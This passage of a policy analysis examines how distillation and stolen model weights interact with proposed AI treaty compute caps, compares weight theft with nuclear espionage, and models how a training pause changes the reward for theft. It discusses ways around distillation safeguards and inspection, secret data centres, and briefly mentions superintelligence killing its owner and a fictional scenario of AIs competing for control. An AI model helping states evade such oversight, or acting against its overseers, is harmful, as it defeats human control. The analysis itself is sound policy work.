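|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples | 4.3 billion | 10²¹ | 0.03% |
| 28.8 million exchanges (the largest count for one company) | 58 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.4% |
| 44.8 million exchanges (four companies) | 90 billion | 2 × 10²² | 0.6% |
| 200 million exchanges (September count) | 400 billion | 8.9 × 10²² | 2.7% |
| V3's pre-training text | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

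The length of an exchange is the least certain input. Long coding sessions could run to 20,000 tokens, which would raise the figure for 44.8 million exchanges to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6 per cent of the base model's pre-training compute. A developer might also train on the text two or three times, or discard most of it. No single student model would have learned from all of it, because the exchanges are divided among competing companies. Even the high estimate is a small share of pre-training, but these differences determine whether a run stays within the 10²³ FLOP that MIRI's draft allows for post-training.

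The draft's main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would rule out training a base model like V3. A state training one from scratch could use as much text as V3 but only about 11 billion active parameters, or keep V3's 37 billion and use only 4.5 trillion tokens, less than a third of what DeepSeek used. DeepSeek's student models immediately smaller and larger than 11 billion parameters scored 55.5 and 69.7 per cent on AIME, so a student trained within the limit could still be useful if its base were as good as theirs. It would be far behind the leading models of 2026. The limit would not have this effect on a state that already has a large base model or can download one, because it would need only the part of training that takes little compute.

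Distillation through a provider's service can't easily replace pre-training, because generating 14.8 trillion tokens at 2,000 per exchange would take 7.4 billion exchanges, about 165 times the 44.8 million. With stolen weights, a state could generate the text itself. At 397 tokens per second per chip, the rate estimated earlier for a large stolen model on H800s, 10,000 chips would take about 43 days. Training on that text would still count towards the cap, so the state would get a better student model from the same number of operations but wouldn't gain a way to use more of them.

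*Distillation Scaling Laws*, an Apple study by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), found that if the teacher already exists, distillation produces a better model than ordinary pre-training up to an amount of compute that rises predictably with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, the advantage disappears. If a developer has to train the teacher as well and wants only one student, ordinary pre-training is the better use of the compute.

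A state that copies a rival's model is always in the favourable case, since the rival has already trained the teacher. A cap also tends to keep the state in the range where distillation works better than ordinary training, because it limits the compute the state may use to train the student. So the treaty would make distillation more attractive relative to ordinary training than it is now.

*Rec-Distill* (2026), an industrial project on models that recommend products or content, found that distillation improved students of every size. Larger students stayed ahead of smaller ones by about as much as before, and the smallest learned the least from a very large teacher. Recommendation models are quite different from language models, but if language models behave similarly, a cap on training compute would still limit how good a student can be, though it would have to be lower to hold students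 to the same level of ability.

### What Chinese models owe to distillation

American officials think much of the capability of Chinese models comes from distilling American ones. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI called distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A House of Representatives committee had concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek "highly likely" made R1 by unlawfully distilling OpenAI's models, according to Mahmood's later testimony to the same committee (2026). A White House memo was more careful about the results. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the memo warned of products that appear to match American models on selected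 benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

DeepSeek gives a different account. It says it pre-trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. This statement covers only pre-training, so it doesn't settle where all the later fine-tuning examples came from.

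R1-Zero is better evidence than the statement. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the required format, without any worked examples to copy. If DeepSeek's report is accurate, distillation after pre-training explains almost none of that gain. It could still explain part of R1's skill at writing, conversation and other work that is hard to mark automatically. Anthropic's claims against DeepSeek involve only about 150,000 exchanges. At 2,000 tokens each, that is 300 million tokens, compared with 4.3 billion in R1's own fine-tuning examples. But *s1* got a large gain from 1,000 examples, so the small number of exchanges doesn't prove that the benefit was small. The count also leaves out any copying from OpenAI.

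The narrowing gap between the two countries' best models is even weaker evidence. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's capability index, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. A later comparison put Claude Fable 5 5 points above Moonshot's Kimi K3. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation", since the scores don't show how much of the narrowing came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineers' own progress. An article in Just Security estimates that Chinese models have lagged by about seven months on average since 2023, and attributes part of that lag to the American advantage in compute. If distillation could fully replace compute, that advantage should have mattered less.

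Documents from inside China suggest that much of the distillation there is meant to produce models below the frontier. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records. Researchers and companies used American models to produce answers, code and solutions, then trained smaller domestic models on them, often to make AI cheap enough for factories. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The records show how widely Chinese organisations use distillation, but not how much worse their best models would be without it.

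A better test would be to cut off access to the teacher models and see how the student models progress, and something like this happened in late 2026. On 26 November, Reuters reported that stronger safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Chinese developers. In The Business Times' version of the report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), unnamed sources say that the Chinese company Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. One of them attributes the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

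The chip rules changed at almost the same time. From 19 November, the United States required licences for overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. According to the same source, Z.AI had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, and the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. On this account, the safeguards were only one cause of a delay of a month or two, and the chip rule could lengthen it. Models with about 3 trillion parameters can also be late for ordinary engineering reasons. The report forecasts that the time between Moonshot's major releases could double from six months to a year or more, but this depends on the company losing its overseas computing power, so it isn't evidence about distillation.

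Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the US government broadcaster Voice of America that safeguards against distillation slow the post-training behind intermediate releases, while limits on remote computing power hurt the large pre-training runs behind flagships. His view agrees with the compute figures above but fits poorly with the Z.AI story. The delayed model was the flagship, while GLM-5.4, an intermediate release built on an existing model, came out three days before the Reuters report. Z.AI may have finished collecting its data for GLM-5.4 before the safeguards improved, or the source may have overstated distillation's role in the delay.

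Moonshot has repeatedly denied the accusations against it and attributes K3's improvement to changes in the model's architecture. It has an interest in saying so, just as American companies have an interest in attributing their rivals' progress to copying. Both distillation and a better architecture could have contributed. One of Reuters' unnamed sources, quoted by cash.ch, says that Moonshot has turned increasingly to Google's and Meta's models for distillation because Claude and ChatGPT have become harder to access. If this is true, the delays of late 2026 show the effect of losing access to some of the models that developers distill from, and losing access to every capable model at once could set them back considerably more.

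## Checking the estimate against nuclear espionage

By the end of 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, so there is no direct precedent for estimating what a thief would gain. The nearest substitute is nuclear espionage, which historians and officials have argued about for decades. Stolen nuclear secrets seem to have saved competent weapons programmes time, perhaps a few years at most. The thieves still had to obtain fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, and usually had to test what they built. Both obstacles are much smaller for a state that steals an AI model, so the nuclear record is a poor reason to think the theft would gain it little.

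### Fuchs and the first Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist who worked on the wartime American bomb project. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he confessed to spying for the Soviet Union since 1942 and passing on crucial secrets of the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Biographer Frank Close thinks Fuchs's information formed the basis of the Soviet project, according to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*.

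Even so, estimates of the time saved are fairly small. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years, while History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* treats two years as conservative. Any such estimate depends on a guess about when Soviet scientists would have built a bomb without espionage. In 1946 the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, one to four years later than the actual test, but a forecast made from outside a secret programme could easily be that far off even if there had been no spying.

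Soviet intelligence officers and scientists also disagreed about the value of the stolen information. In the 1990s, former intelligence officers claimed that their reports had made the bomb possible. This infuriated the scientists, who published the secret record of their own work. They admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid wrong approaches, but said they still had to answer many questions themselves.

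Fuchs could hand over papers but not plutonium. The Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors to turn some of it into plutonium, and extract the plutonium. A simple rule shows why this limits what a stolen design is worth:

date of first bomb = the later of (date the design is ready) and (date the material is ready).

Stealing a design makes it available sooner, but this saves no more time once the design is ready before the material. Beyond that point, a thief can save more time only by getting the material sooner, for instance by stealing a method of making it.

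### Khan and the centrifuges

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole such a method from Urenco, a British, German and Dutch consortium that enriched uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin very fast to separate one form of uranium from another. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) records that Khan joined a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner in May 1972 and visited the centrifuge plant at Almelo within a week. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a relaxed place, with a snack shop in the centrifuge building, where workers often saw Khan walking around with a notebook. According to the Nuclear Museum, he returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with stolen designs and founded a laboratory the next year.

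Pakistan then spent years on engineering, and in the early 1980s it began testing devices that contained no fissile material. Khan later said that in 1982 China gave Pakistan a basic weapon design and enough weapon-grade uranium for two bombs, according to Ploughshares' *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts*. If he was right, Pakistan still had a use for foreign uranium more than six years after he brought the centrifuge designs home. State Department analysts concluded in 1983 that China was helping Pakistan to produce fissile material and possibly to design weapons, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2004). Chinese diplomats repeatedly denied this.

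Pakistan may have had help with testing as well. Dawn reported that Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the US Air Force, believes China tested Pakistan's first bomb for it in 1990. His reasons include the weapon's design and conversations with Chinese nuclear experts, and outsiders can't easily check them. Pakistan didn't openly test a bomb on its own soil until 1998. A state under an AI treaty might similarly ask a partner outside the treaty to train its models.

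Khan's theft is like stealing a developer's training code and methods rather than its weights. The thief would still have to train a model, and for a leading model that run would break the compute cap and occupy thousands of chips. Inspectors could look for such a run, but finding it might not be enough to stop it. According to the National Security Archive, the Carter administration discovered in the late 1970s that Pakistan had acquired key elements of a weapons capability and tried to discourage the programme. Pakistan continued it, and Khan's network later spread the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

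### The W-88 and the Cox Committee

The alleged Chinese theft of American warhead designs is the closest parallel to a limit on training, because people disagreed about whether stolen designs could replace tests. In 1995 someone approached the CIA outside China with a secret Chinese document containing information about American warheads, including the W-88, a small, modern warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent this person, but China's motive remains unclear.

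A House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox published its findings on Chinese espionage in May 1999. Its chapter on warheads, *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (U.S. House Select Committee, 1999), claims that China stole classified information on seven warheads and that this saved it years of effort. The committee reasoned that the information spared Chinese designers mistakes and failed approaches because it came from designs already known to work.

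The committee also argued that China had carried out too few nuclear tests to have developed advanced warheads on its own. China carried out 45 between 1964 and 1996, compared with about 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and 210 by France.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Garwin, in *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads*, points out that China tested its first thermonuclear weapon little more than two years after its first atomic bomb, which suggests that its designers could make a lot of progress with few tests. He also notes that Britain carried out 45 tests. But Britain had access to American design information under a 1958 agreement, so its record gives the committee some support. A state that can study another's proven designs may well need fewer tests.

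American intelligence agencies were more cautious than the committee. They judged that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons by steering designers away from less promising approaches, according to *China*, a report for Congress (Kan, 2000). The agencies didn't know whether China had obtained blueprints, and they saw no new weapons in its deployed forces. A presidential panel led by former senator Warren Rudman agreed with them, rejecting claims that China had learned very little and claims that it had nearly duplicated the W-88.

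Outside experts criticized the committee's report more directly. In the nuclear chapter of Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), *The Cox Committee Report*, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky calls its allegations largely unsupported. He thinks a country is extremely unlikely to copy a particular warhead from partial information without drawings, and that China would more plausibly use the ideas to improve its own designs. Nicholas Rostow, who had worked for the committee, replied that its important findings rested almost entirely on classified information. That may be true, but it means outsiders cannot check them.

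Garwin doubts that China would have reproduced the W-88 even if it had every detail. Doing so would have taken massive investment, and the warhead's main advantage, accuracy, mattered little to a country that only needed to be able to hit cities in retaliation. Cole (1999) reports in *Strategic Weapons* that Jay Davis, who headed a Pentagon agency, likewise said China would need years of experiments and engineering. Critics of the Clinton administration dismissed his statement as a whitewash.

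The intelligence agencies' assessment is probably the best guide because it makes the weakest claims. But it also shows how little a victim may know about a theft. The committee dated the loss of the W-88 information to between 1984 and 1992, so the United States found out three to eleven years after the loss. In 2000 the FBI was still looking for the source and had shifted its search from the weapons laboratories to the Pentagon and its contractors.

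The committee described China's alleged method as a "mosaic" approach, in which many people each collect small pieces of information that experts in China then fit together. Distillation is similar in that a developer asks a rival's model millions of questions and gains from the sum of many small answers. The agencies couldn't separate what China had learned by spying from what it had learned from publications or worked out itself, and claims about Chinese AI models now raise much the same difficulty.

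### Whether a ban protects against stolen designs

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The Cox Committee thought the ban made American secrets more valuable to China. The committee reasoned that if China stole American test data and the computer programs that simulate nuclear explosions, it could use the results of American tests and might need fewer of its own, which monitors could detect.

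Panofsky and Garwin concluded the opposite, that a test ban is the best protection against stolen designs. They argued that China couldn't responsibly deploy a new warhead based on stolen information until it had tested one. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said no nation would stockpile a device based on another's computer codes. Such codes are incomplete, and their users have adjusted them to fit particular designs, so a foreign designer can't be sure where they give wrong results.

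China's record fits the critics' argument fairly well. Whatever information it had stolen, China still ran a series of tests from 1992 to 1996 and was the last of the five declared nuclear powers to stop. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* explains that Chinese designers needed time to perfect a smaller, lighter warhead. Stolen information evidently didn't make testing unnecessary. It may still have reduced the number of tests, since nobody knows how many China would have needed without it.

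However, the critics' argument fails for an AI treaty because it depends on the gap between a design on paper and a working weapon. Stolen weights have no such gap, since the owner has already trained and tested the model. The thief can check it with ordinary inference, which MIRI's draft permits. The committee may have been wrong about what China could do with stolen warhead data, but its concern applies well to stolen weights.

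The critics' argument applies to stolen training methods, because whoever obtains them still needs a large training run to produce a leading model. It also applies in part to improving a stolen model, since further training counts towards the draft's post-training cap. A training limit can therefore restrain the use of some secrets, but not the use of a model that already exists.

Neither kind of ban works unless states accept it and monitors can detect violations. The US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999 (Garwin, *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and US National Security*). *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes American officials who allege that China secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Schneider is defending the American decision to resume testing, and the officials serve the government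 that made it, so the allegation needs independent support. If it is true, the public accusation came years after the test. Accusations under an AI treaty could be similarly delayed when a training run is not far above the treaty's limits.

### Comparing the thefts item by item

The table compares the three nuclear cases with the theft of training methods and the theft of weights. The cost of copying refers to making another working bomb, centrifuge or model, since the information itself is cheap to copy in every case.

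| What the thief takes | Cost of another working copy | What the thief still needs | What inspectors or rivals can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs: information about the atomic bomb | More fissile material and manufacturing | Plutonium, factories, answers to open questions | Nuclear tests |
| Khan: centrifuge designs | Another precisely made machine | Years of engineering, uranium, a weapon design | Signs of an enrichment programme |
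| W-88: partial design information | More fissile material and manufacturing | Difficult manufacturing and, on the critics' view, tests | Nuclear tests |
| AI training methods | Another full training run | Data, engineers and thousands of chips | A large training run |
| AI model weights | Almost nothing for the file, plus chips to run it | Chips, serving software and a harness | Chips doing what looks like ordinary inference |

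In the nuclear cases, the state that stole the secret still had to carry out a large and unusual project before the secret was of any military use. The same is true of a state that steals AI training methods. If it steals weights instead, the remaining work is mostly software engineering, which a small team can do indoors on hardware the state may already own.

### Fissile material and chips

People who design AI treaties often treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material, because both are scarce, physical and hard to make. The arithmetic is similar as well. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Modernizing from Behind* (2018) explains that the number of warheads China can produce depends on its stock of fissile material and on how much each warhead needs:

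warheads = fissile material ÷ material per warhead.

The number of copies of a stolen model that a state can run likewise depends on how many chips it has and how many copies each chip can run.

Designers learn from nuclear tests how to use less material in each warhead, and better serving software similarly lets each chip run more copies of a model. But the software can improve much faster than warhead designs, sometimes within weeks.

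The biggest problem with the comparison is that advanced chips have many more civilian uses than nuclear material. Weapon-grade uranium and plutonium have so few that an undeclared store of either is strong evidence of a violation. Businesses use advanced chips for everything from weather forecasting to customer service, so finding a thousand of them running a language model is very weak evidence. An operator can also switch chips from a stolen model to lawful work before an inspector arrives, whereas the uranium in a warhead stays there.

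Chips also move between countries much more easily than fissile material. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists said that, apart from the transfer Khan described, he and his colleagues knew of no nuclear power that had given highly enriched uranium to a non-nuclear state for military use. Companies routinely sell advanced chips abroad and rent out time on them, subject to export controls. The Soviet Union and Pakistan needed years to build plants that made fissile material, but a state with a stolen model could start a small cyber operation with about a hundred older chips.

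In some ways, chips are easier to control than plutonium, because they wear out and fall behind newer ones, while plutonium lasts for thousands of years. If a treaty stopped new supplies from the few factories that make advanced chips, a thief's computing power would shrink over the years.

### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

Writers on AI treaties have used nuclear history mainly to ask whether states would accept inspections. The 2023 proposal for a global compute cap drew on principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers the objection that disclosing chip locations and letting inspectors examine the chips would expose data and software to spies and saboteurs. It replies that states have managed a similar problem before. Nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy facilities to international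 inspectors, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

That is a good answer to worries about location, since knowing where a data centre is doesn't give anyone its models, but it is a weaker answer to worries about access. A government whose inspector stole a warhead's design would still have years of work to do, whereas stolen model weights would give it the capability itself. The optimism on this point in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* depends on secure, privacy-preserving ways to inspect chips. Until those exist, the nuclear precedent understates the risk of inspection to AI developers.

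The comparison can also exaggerate the danger of theft. A thief's scientists can learn from a stolen warhead design and use it to build better weapons, whereas stolen weights give little help in making the next model. Warhead designs also stay useful for much longer. Panofsky says the W-88 was about thirty years old in 1999, when it was still the most modern warhead in the American submarine fleet. A leading AI model falls behind within months unless development pauses.

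How much a theft helps depends on what the thief already has. China already had thermonuclear weapons, and President Clinton said in April 1999 that it had "only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in fifteen years. One estimate puts Chinese AI models about seven months behind American ones. If that is right, stealing an American model already on sale saves roughly seven months, which is near the bottom of the range of estimates for the time Fuchs saved the Soviet Union.

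Under a treaty, however, the time saved could be much greater. Fuchs shortened work that the Soviet Union was free to do anyway, but a state that obeys a compute cap may not train a leading model however long it waits. Its only lawful way to catch up is to find better training methods. Grok 4 took about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI's draft allows. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, a state training at the cap would need

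log 500 ÷ log 3 ≈ 5.7 years

to match it. That is nearly three times the upper estimate for Fuchs, and MIRI's draft would make the wait longer by restricting research into better methods. The saving would be smaller for a state that already had strong models when the treaty began, because it could go on using those.

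## Judging how a pause in frontier training changes the reward for theft

A pause that stops everyone's training also stops a stolen model from going out of date. Going by Epoch AI's capability index, a Chinese developer that stole a leading American model in the summer of 2026 would have saved about four months. If a treaty had then stopped that developer's own training, the stolen model would have stayed ahead of anything the developer could build for as long as the pause lasted. But a pause also gives defenders time to secure their weights, and no better models to steal appear while it lasts. The risk is probably highest in the last few months before a pause and the first year or so after it begins.

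### How long a copy stays ahead

The reward for theft depends on how much better the stolen model is than the thief's own best model, and on how long it stays better. Let G be the gap between the two in points on some measure of capability, and let r be the number of points that the thief's own models gain each year. The copy doesn't improve, so the thief's own models catch up with it after

time saved = G ÷ r.

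Epoch AI's index combines results on more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. SCSP reports scores of 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, a gap of 5 points. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. If Chinese models keep improving at that rate, stealing Fable 5 would save Chinese developers 5/14 of a year, or 4.3 months. At 15 points a year, it would save them four months.

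A stolen model would also fall behind other developers' models, as Kimi K3 did. It fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By the time the thief's own models had caught up with the stolen one, the original owner would again lead by about 5 points.

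A full pause sets r to zero and stops the owner's progress as well. To count both the size of the copy's lead and its duration, we can measure the lead in point-years, where one point-year is a lead of one point for one year. Without a pause, the lead shrinks steadily from G to zero. A thief who steals the model on the first day of a pause of P years keeps the whole lead until the pause ends, so

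total lead = G × P + G² ÷ (2r).

The table uses 14 points a year for progress outside the pause. Its smallest gap, 3 points, is the one from January 2025.

| Gap in points | Time saved without a pause | Total lead, no pause | One-year pause | Two-year pause | Five-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 months | 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 15 |
| 5 | 4.3 months | 0.9 | 5.9 | 11 | 26 |
| 8 | 6.9 months | 2.3 | 10 | 18 | 42 |
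| 16 | 13.7 months | 9.1 | 25 | 41 | 89 |

A five-year pause multiplies the total by 29 for a gap of 5 points and by about 10 for a gap of 16 points. A larger gap takes longer to close even without a pause, so the pause increases its total by a smaller factor.

Models could still improve during a real pause, because training methods could get better. If the thief's own models gained 2 points a year during the pause, they would close a 5-point gap in two and a half years. A slowdown to half the present speed would only double the time that theft saves, to 8.6 months.

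### How large the gap is

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. At 14 points a year, that is about 8 points on average, with a range of 5 to 16. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI also thinks the gap is widening, whereas Artificial Analysis' index shows it holding fairly steady. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and says chip controls and safeguards against distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

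These figures compare models by release date. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. A thief can steal an unreleased model, so the longer figure is better for estimating what the thief could gain.

Converting between months and points also introduces errors. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months, but at 14 points a year it takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points. Developers release models at intervals, so matching a trailing model to the nearest leading one above or below it will overstate or understate the delay, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US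 Frontier?* The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5. If the scores of Fable 5 and K3 are about as uncertain and their errors are independent, the true gap could easily be anywhere from 3 to 7 points, a saving of two and a half to six months.

For a state with no strong developer of its own, the relevant gap is between open-weight and closed models, about 8 points.

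An index point doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of military advantage either. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how a marginal advantage in a leading model is supposed to become military domination, and the index can't be used to answer that question. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro nearly matched the top American models in mathematics but did much worse in cybersecurity, so a state that wants a model for hacking could gain more from theft than the overall gap suggests. A thief who has a model at 158 points and steals one at 163 gains a dangerous ability if it first appears between those scores, but not if it first appears at 170.

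Total lead also counts one point for five years the same as five points for one year, so it probably understates the effect of a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of staying a year or two behind on models, partly by stealing American advances, and winning by building AI into factories, drones and weapons faster. That work takes years, so a thief could hardly begin it in four months with a better model but could finish much of it during a five-year pause.

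### What a pause takes away from a thief

A pause works against theft partly by removing the chance to steal a more capable model later. That chance matters a great deal in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast in which Chinese leaders think they can steal a leading American company's weights perhaps only once, because the company will notice and tighten its security. They can take its current model, Agent-1, or wait for a more capable one and risk being locked out. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. A month later, the American company has made the advances that lead to Agent-3.

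Under a pause, a thief has no reason to wait for a stronger successor such as Agent-3. The thief also loses a year of use for each year of delay, or 5 point-years if the gap is 5 points. Stealing as early as possible is best, so a pause brings thefts forward and also makes the stolen model's advantage last longer.

A pause also gives defenders time, since they no longer have to secure a new and larger model every few months. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 20 per cent chance of success in the first year of a pause. If the defences never improved, the chance of at least one theft in five years would be 67 per cent. If better security halved the annual chance each year, it would be 34 per cent, with more than half of the risk in the first year. But security doesn't improve automatically. A developer that can't sell a new model may have less money for it, so a treaty should require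 the spending.

A pause could also remove the main reward for theft in *AI 2027*, which is faster AI research. *AI 2027* estimates that stealing Agent-1 would speed up Chinese AI research by nearly 50 per cent. If a treaty bans that research and inspectors can enforce the ban, a thief can use the stolen model for hacking, analysis or ordinary work, but not to build a successor. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, like any rule on how people use a model.

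Finally, developers with similar models have little to steal from each other however long a pause lasts, because the pause doesn't create a gap between them. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario set in the same fictional world in which China also steals Agent-2, puts the leading American company about a month ahead of its American competitors and the Chinese one more than six months behind. At 14 points a year, a one-month lead is about 1 point, so even a five-year pause would make stealing from a rival one month ahead worth less than 6 point-years.

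### The months before a pause

A pause adds little to the reward for a theft long before it, because the thief's own models overtake the copy before training stops. With a gap of 5 points and a pause of five years, a theft one year before the pause gives a total lead of 0.9 point-years, the same as with no pause. A theft three months before the pause gives 8.4 point-years, and one just before it gives 26. The period in which a coming pause raises the reward for theft is therefore about as long as the time a theft would normally save, which is about seven months for the average American lead over China.

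The model a thief could take may also be better than usual in those months. A developer that knows training will stop has a strong incentive to finish one last large model, and may not have released it when the pause begins. If that model is equivalent to six months of progress beyond the best one on sale, the gap grows from 5 points to 12, and stealing it just before a five-year pause gives a total lead of 65 point-years.

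Withholding a model gives rivals another reason to steal it. Andrew Lohn told a commission of the US Congress that because Anthropic hadn't made its Mythos model available, China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. He added that AI companies are even more attractive targets because they hold thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities (Lohn 2026, *Andrew Lohn Testimony*).

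Advance notice also helps a thief prepare somewhere to run the copy. Scher warns that a government expecting inspectors to collect its chips in a year might set up a secret data centre first. He is worried about secret research projects, but the same chips could run a stolen model.

Drafters could reduce these risks by requiring developers to secure their weights, and governments to declare their chips, before the date of the pause becomes public. They could also stop new large runs as soon as negotiations begin, so that nobody has time to train one last model. Under the second measure, however, a state that is behind would have to accept its position before it knew the terms of the treaty, which might make it more tempted to steal.

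### When only one side stops

If the United States paused alone and China kept training at the present rate, Chinese models would close a 5-point gap in about four months without theft. Theft would give China the same capability at once, but it would save no more than it does now. Once Chinese models had caught up, the United States would have no better models for China to steal.

This changes if stolen weights speed up Chinese research. Suppose points on the index rise in proportion to research speed, which overstates the gain because chips also limit progress. With research 50 per cent faster, as in *AI 2027*, China would gain 21 points a year instead of 14. After a year it would be 16 points ahead of a paused United States rather than 9.

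The calculation also assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, but ChinaTalk argues that it does. Chinese developers save effort by following a few months behind, since they can distil American models, copy proven methods, and buy training data after it becomes cheap. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power should by itself produce a 13-month lead, and that distillation closes half of that gap. ChinaTalk thinks China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models to follow.

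If that is right, an American pause would slow China too, and a stolen model would stay ahead of China's own models for longer. If Chinese progress fell by half, theft would save China 8.6 months. If Chinese progress nearly stopped, China would gain almost as much from theft as under a pause that bound both sides. Greater Chinese dependence on American advances therefore makes a unilateral pause safer for the American lead, but it also makes a successful theft more valuable.

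An agreement that stopped only the weaker party's training would give that party the greatest incentive to steal. Its best model would stay at 158 while the best American model kept improving, and after two years the gap would be 33 points instead of 5. The weaker state would also have a reason to steal again whenever a better model appeared. No state is likely to sign such a treaty openly, but a treaty that exempted national-security projects could have much the same effect. Only a state with enough chips could use the exemption to train leading models. Chip controls on one country create a weaker form of this incentive.

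### Deterring a thief by threatening sabotage

In the same talk, Scher shows an escalation ladder from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper's proposal, better known as MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), relies on each state knowing that rivals could wreck its attempt to dominate through AI. The ladder lists increasingly severe ways for a state to sabotage or slow a rival's AI development. Scher treats such attacks as a last resort against states that break a treaty or refuse to join one.

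A threat of this kind deters theft only if

chance of being caught × cost of the punishment > value of the stolen model.

A five-year pause makes the total lead from a 5-point gap 29 times as large, so a threat that was strong enough to deter theft before the pause may be too weak during it. Sabotage also works better against training than against theft. Damaging enough chips stops a large training run, but attacking a thief's data centre may stop only the copies running there, because the thief can keep the stolen weights elsewhere and run them on other chips. In *AI 2027*, the American president responds to China's theft with cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but they do little immediate damage because China has already moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power to a well-defended site.

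Deterrence might also stop everyone from training more capable models, even without a treaty or inspectors. A stolen model would then keep its value for longer, as it would under an agreed pause.

### MIRI's case for stopping early

Scher argues for stopping soon because nobody knows how close AI development is to disaster, and compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog. Stopping early would also limit the harm from theft, since any model a thief could take would be less capable. It would also spare inspectors the harder task of policing how people run models.

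He also argues that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because it would kill its owner along with everyone else. This may discourage a state from building it, but it gives no reason to avoid stealing a less capable model. A successful pause would keep all models below superintelligence, so a stolen one could be useful to its new owner without being likely to kill everyone.

### The debate over pacing

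In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development rather than stopping it. He said that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, but he still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

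Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so he wants to keep that lead as large as possible. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he would do this with chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and tighter security. The first two increase the reward for theft. If IFP is right that distillation recovers about half of a 13-month lead, ending distillation would double both the gap and the time that a theft would save. The rest of his plan therefore depends on tighter security, which should come first.

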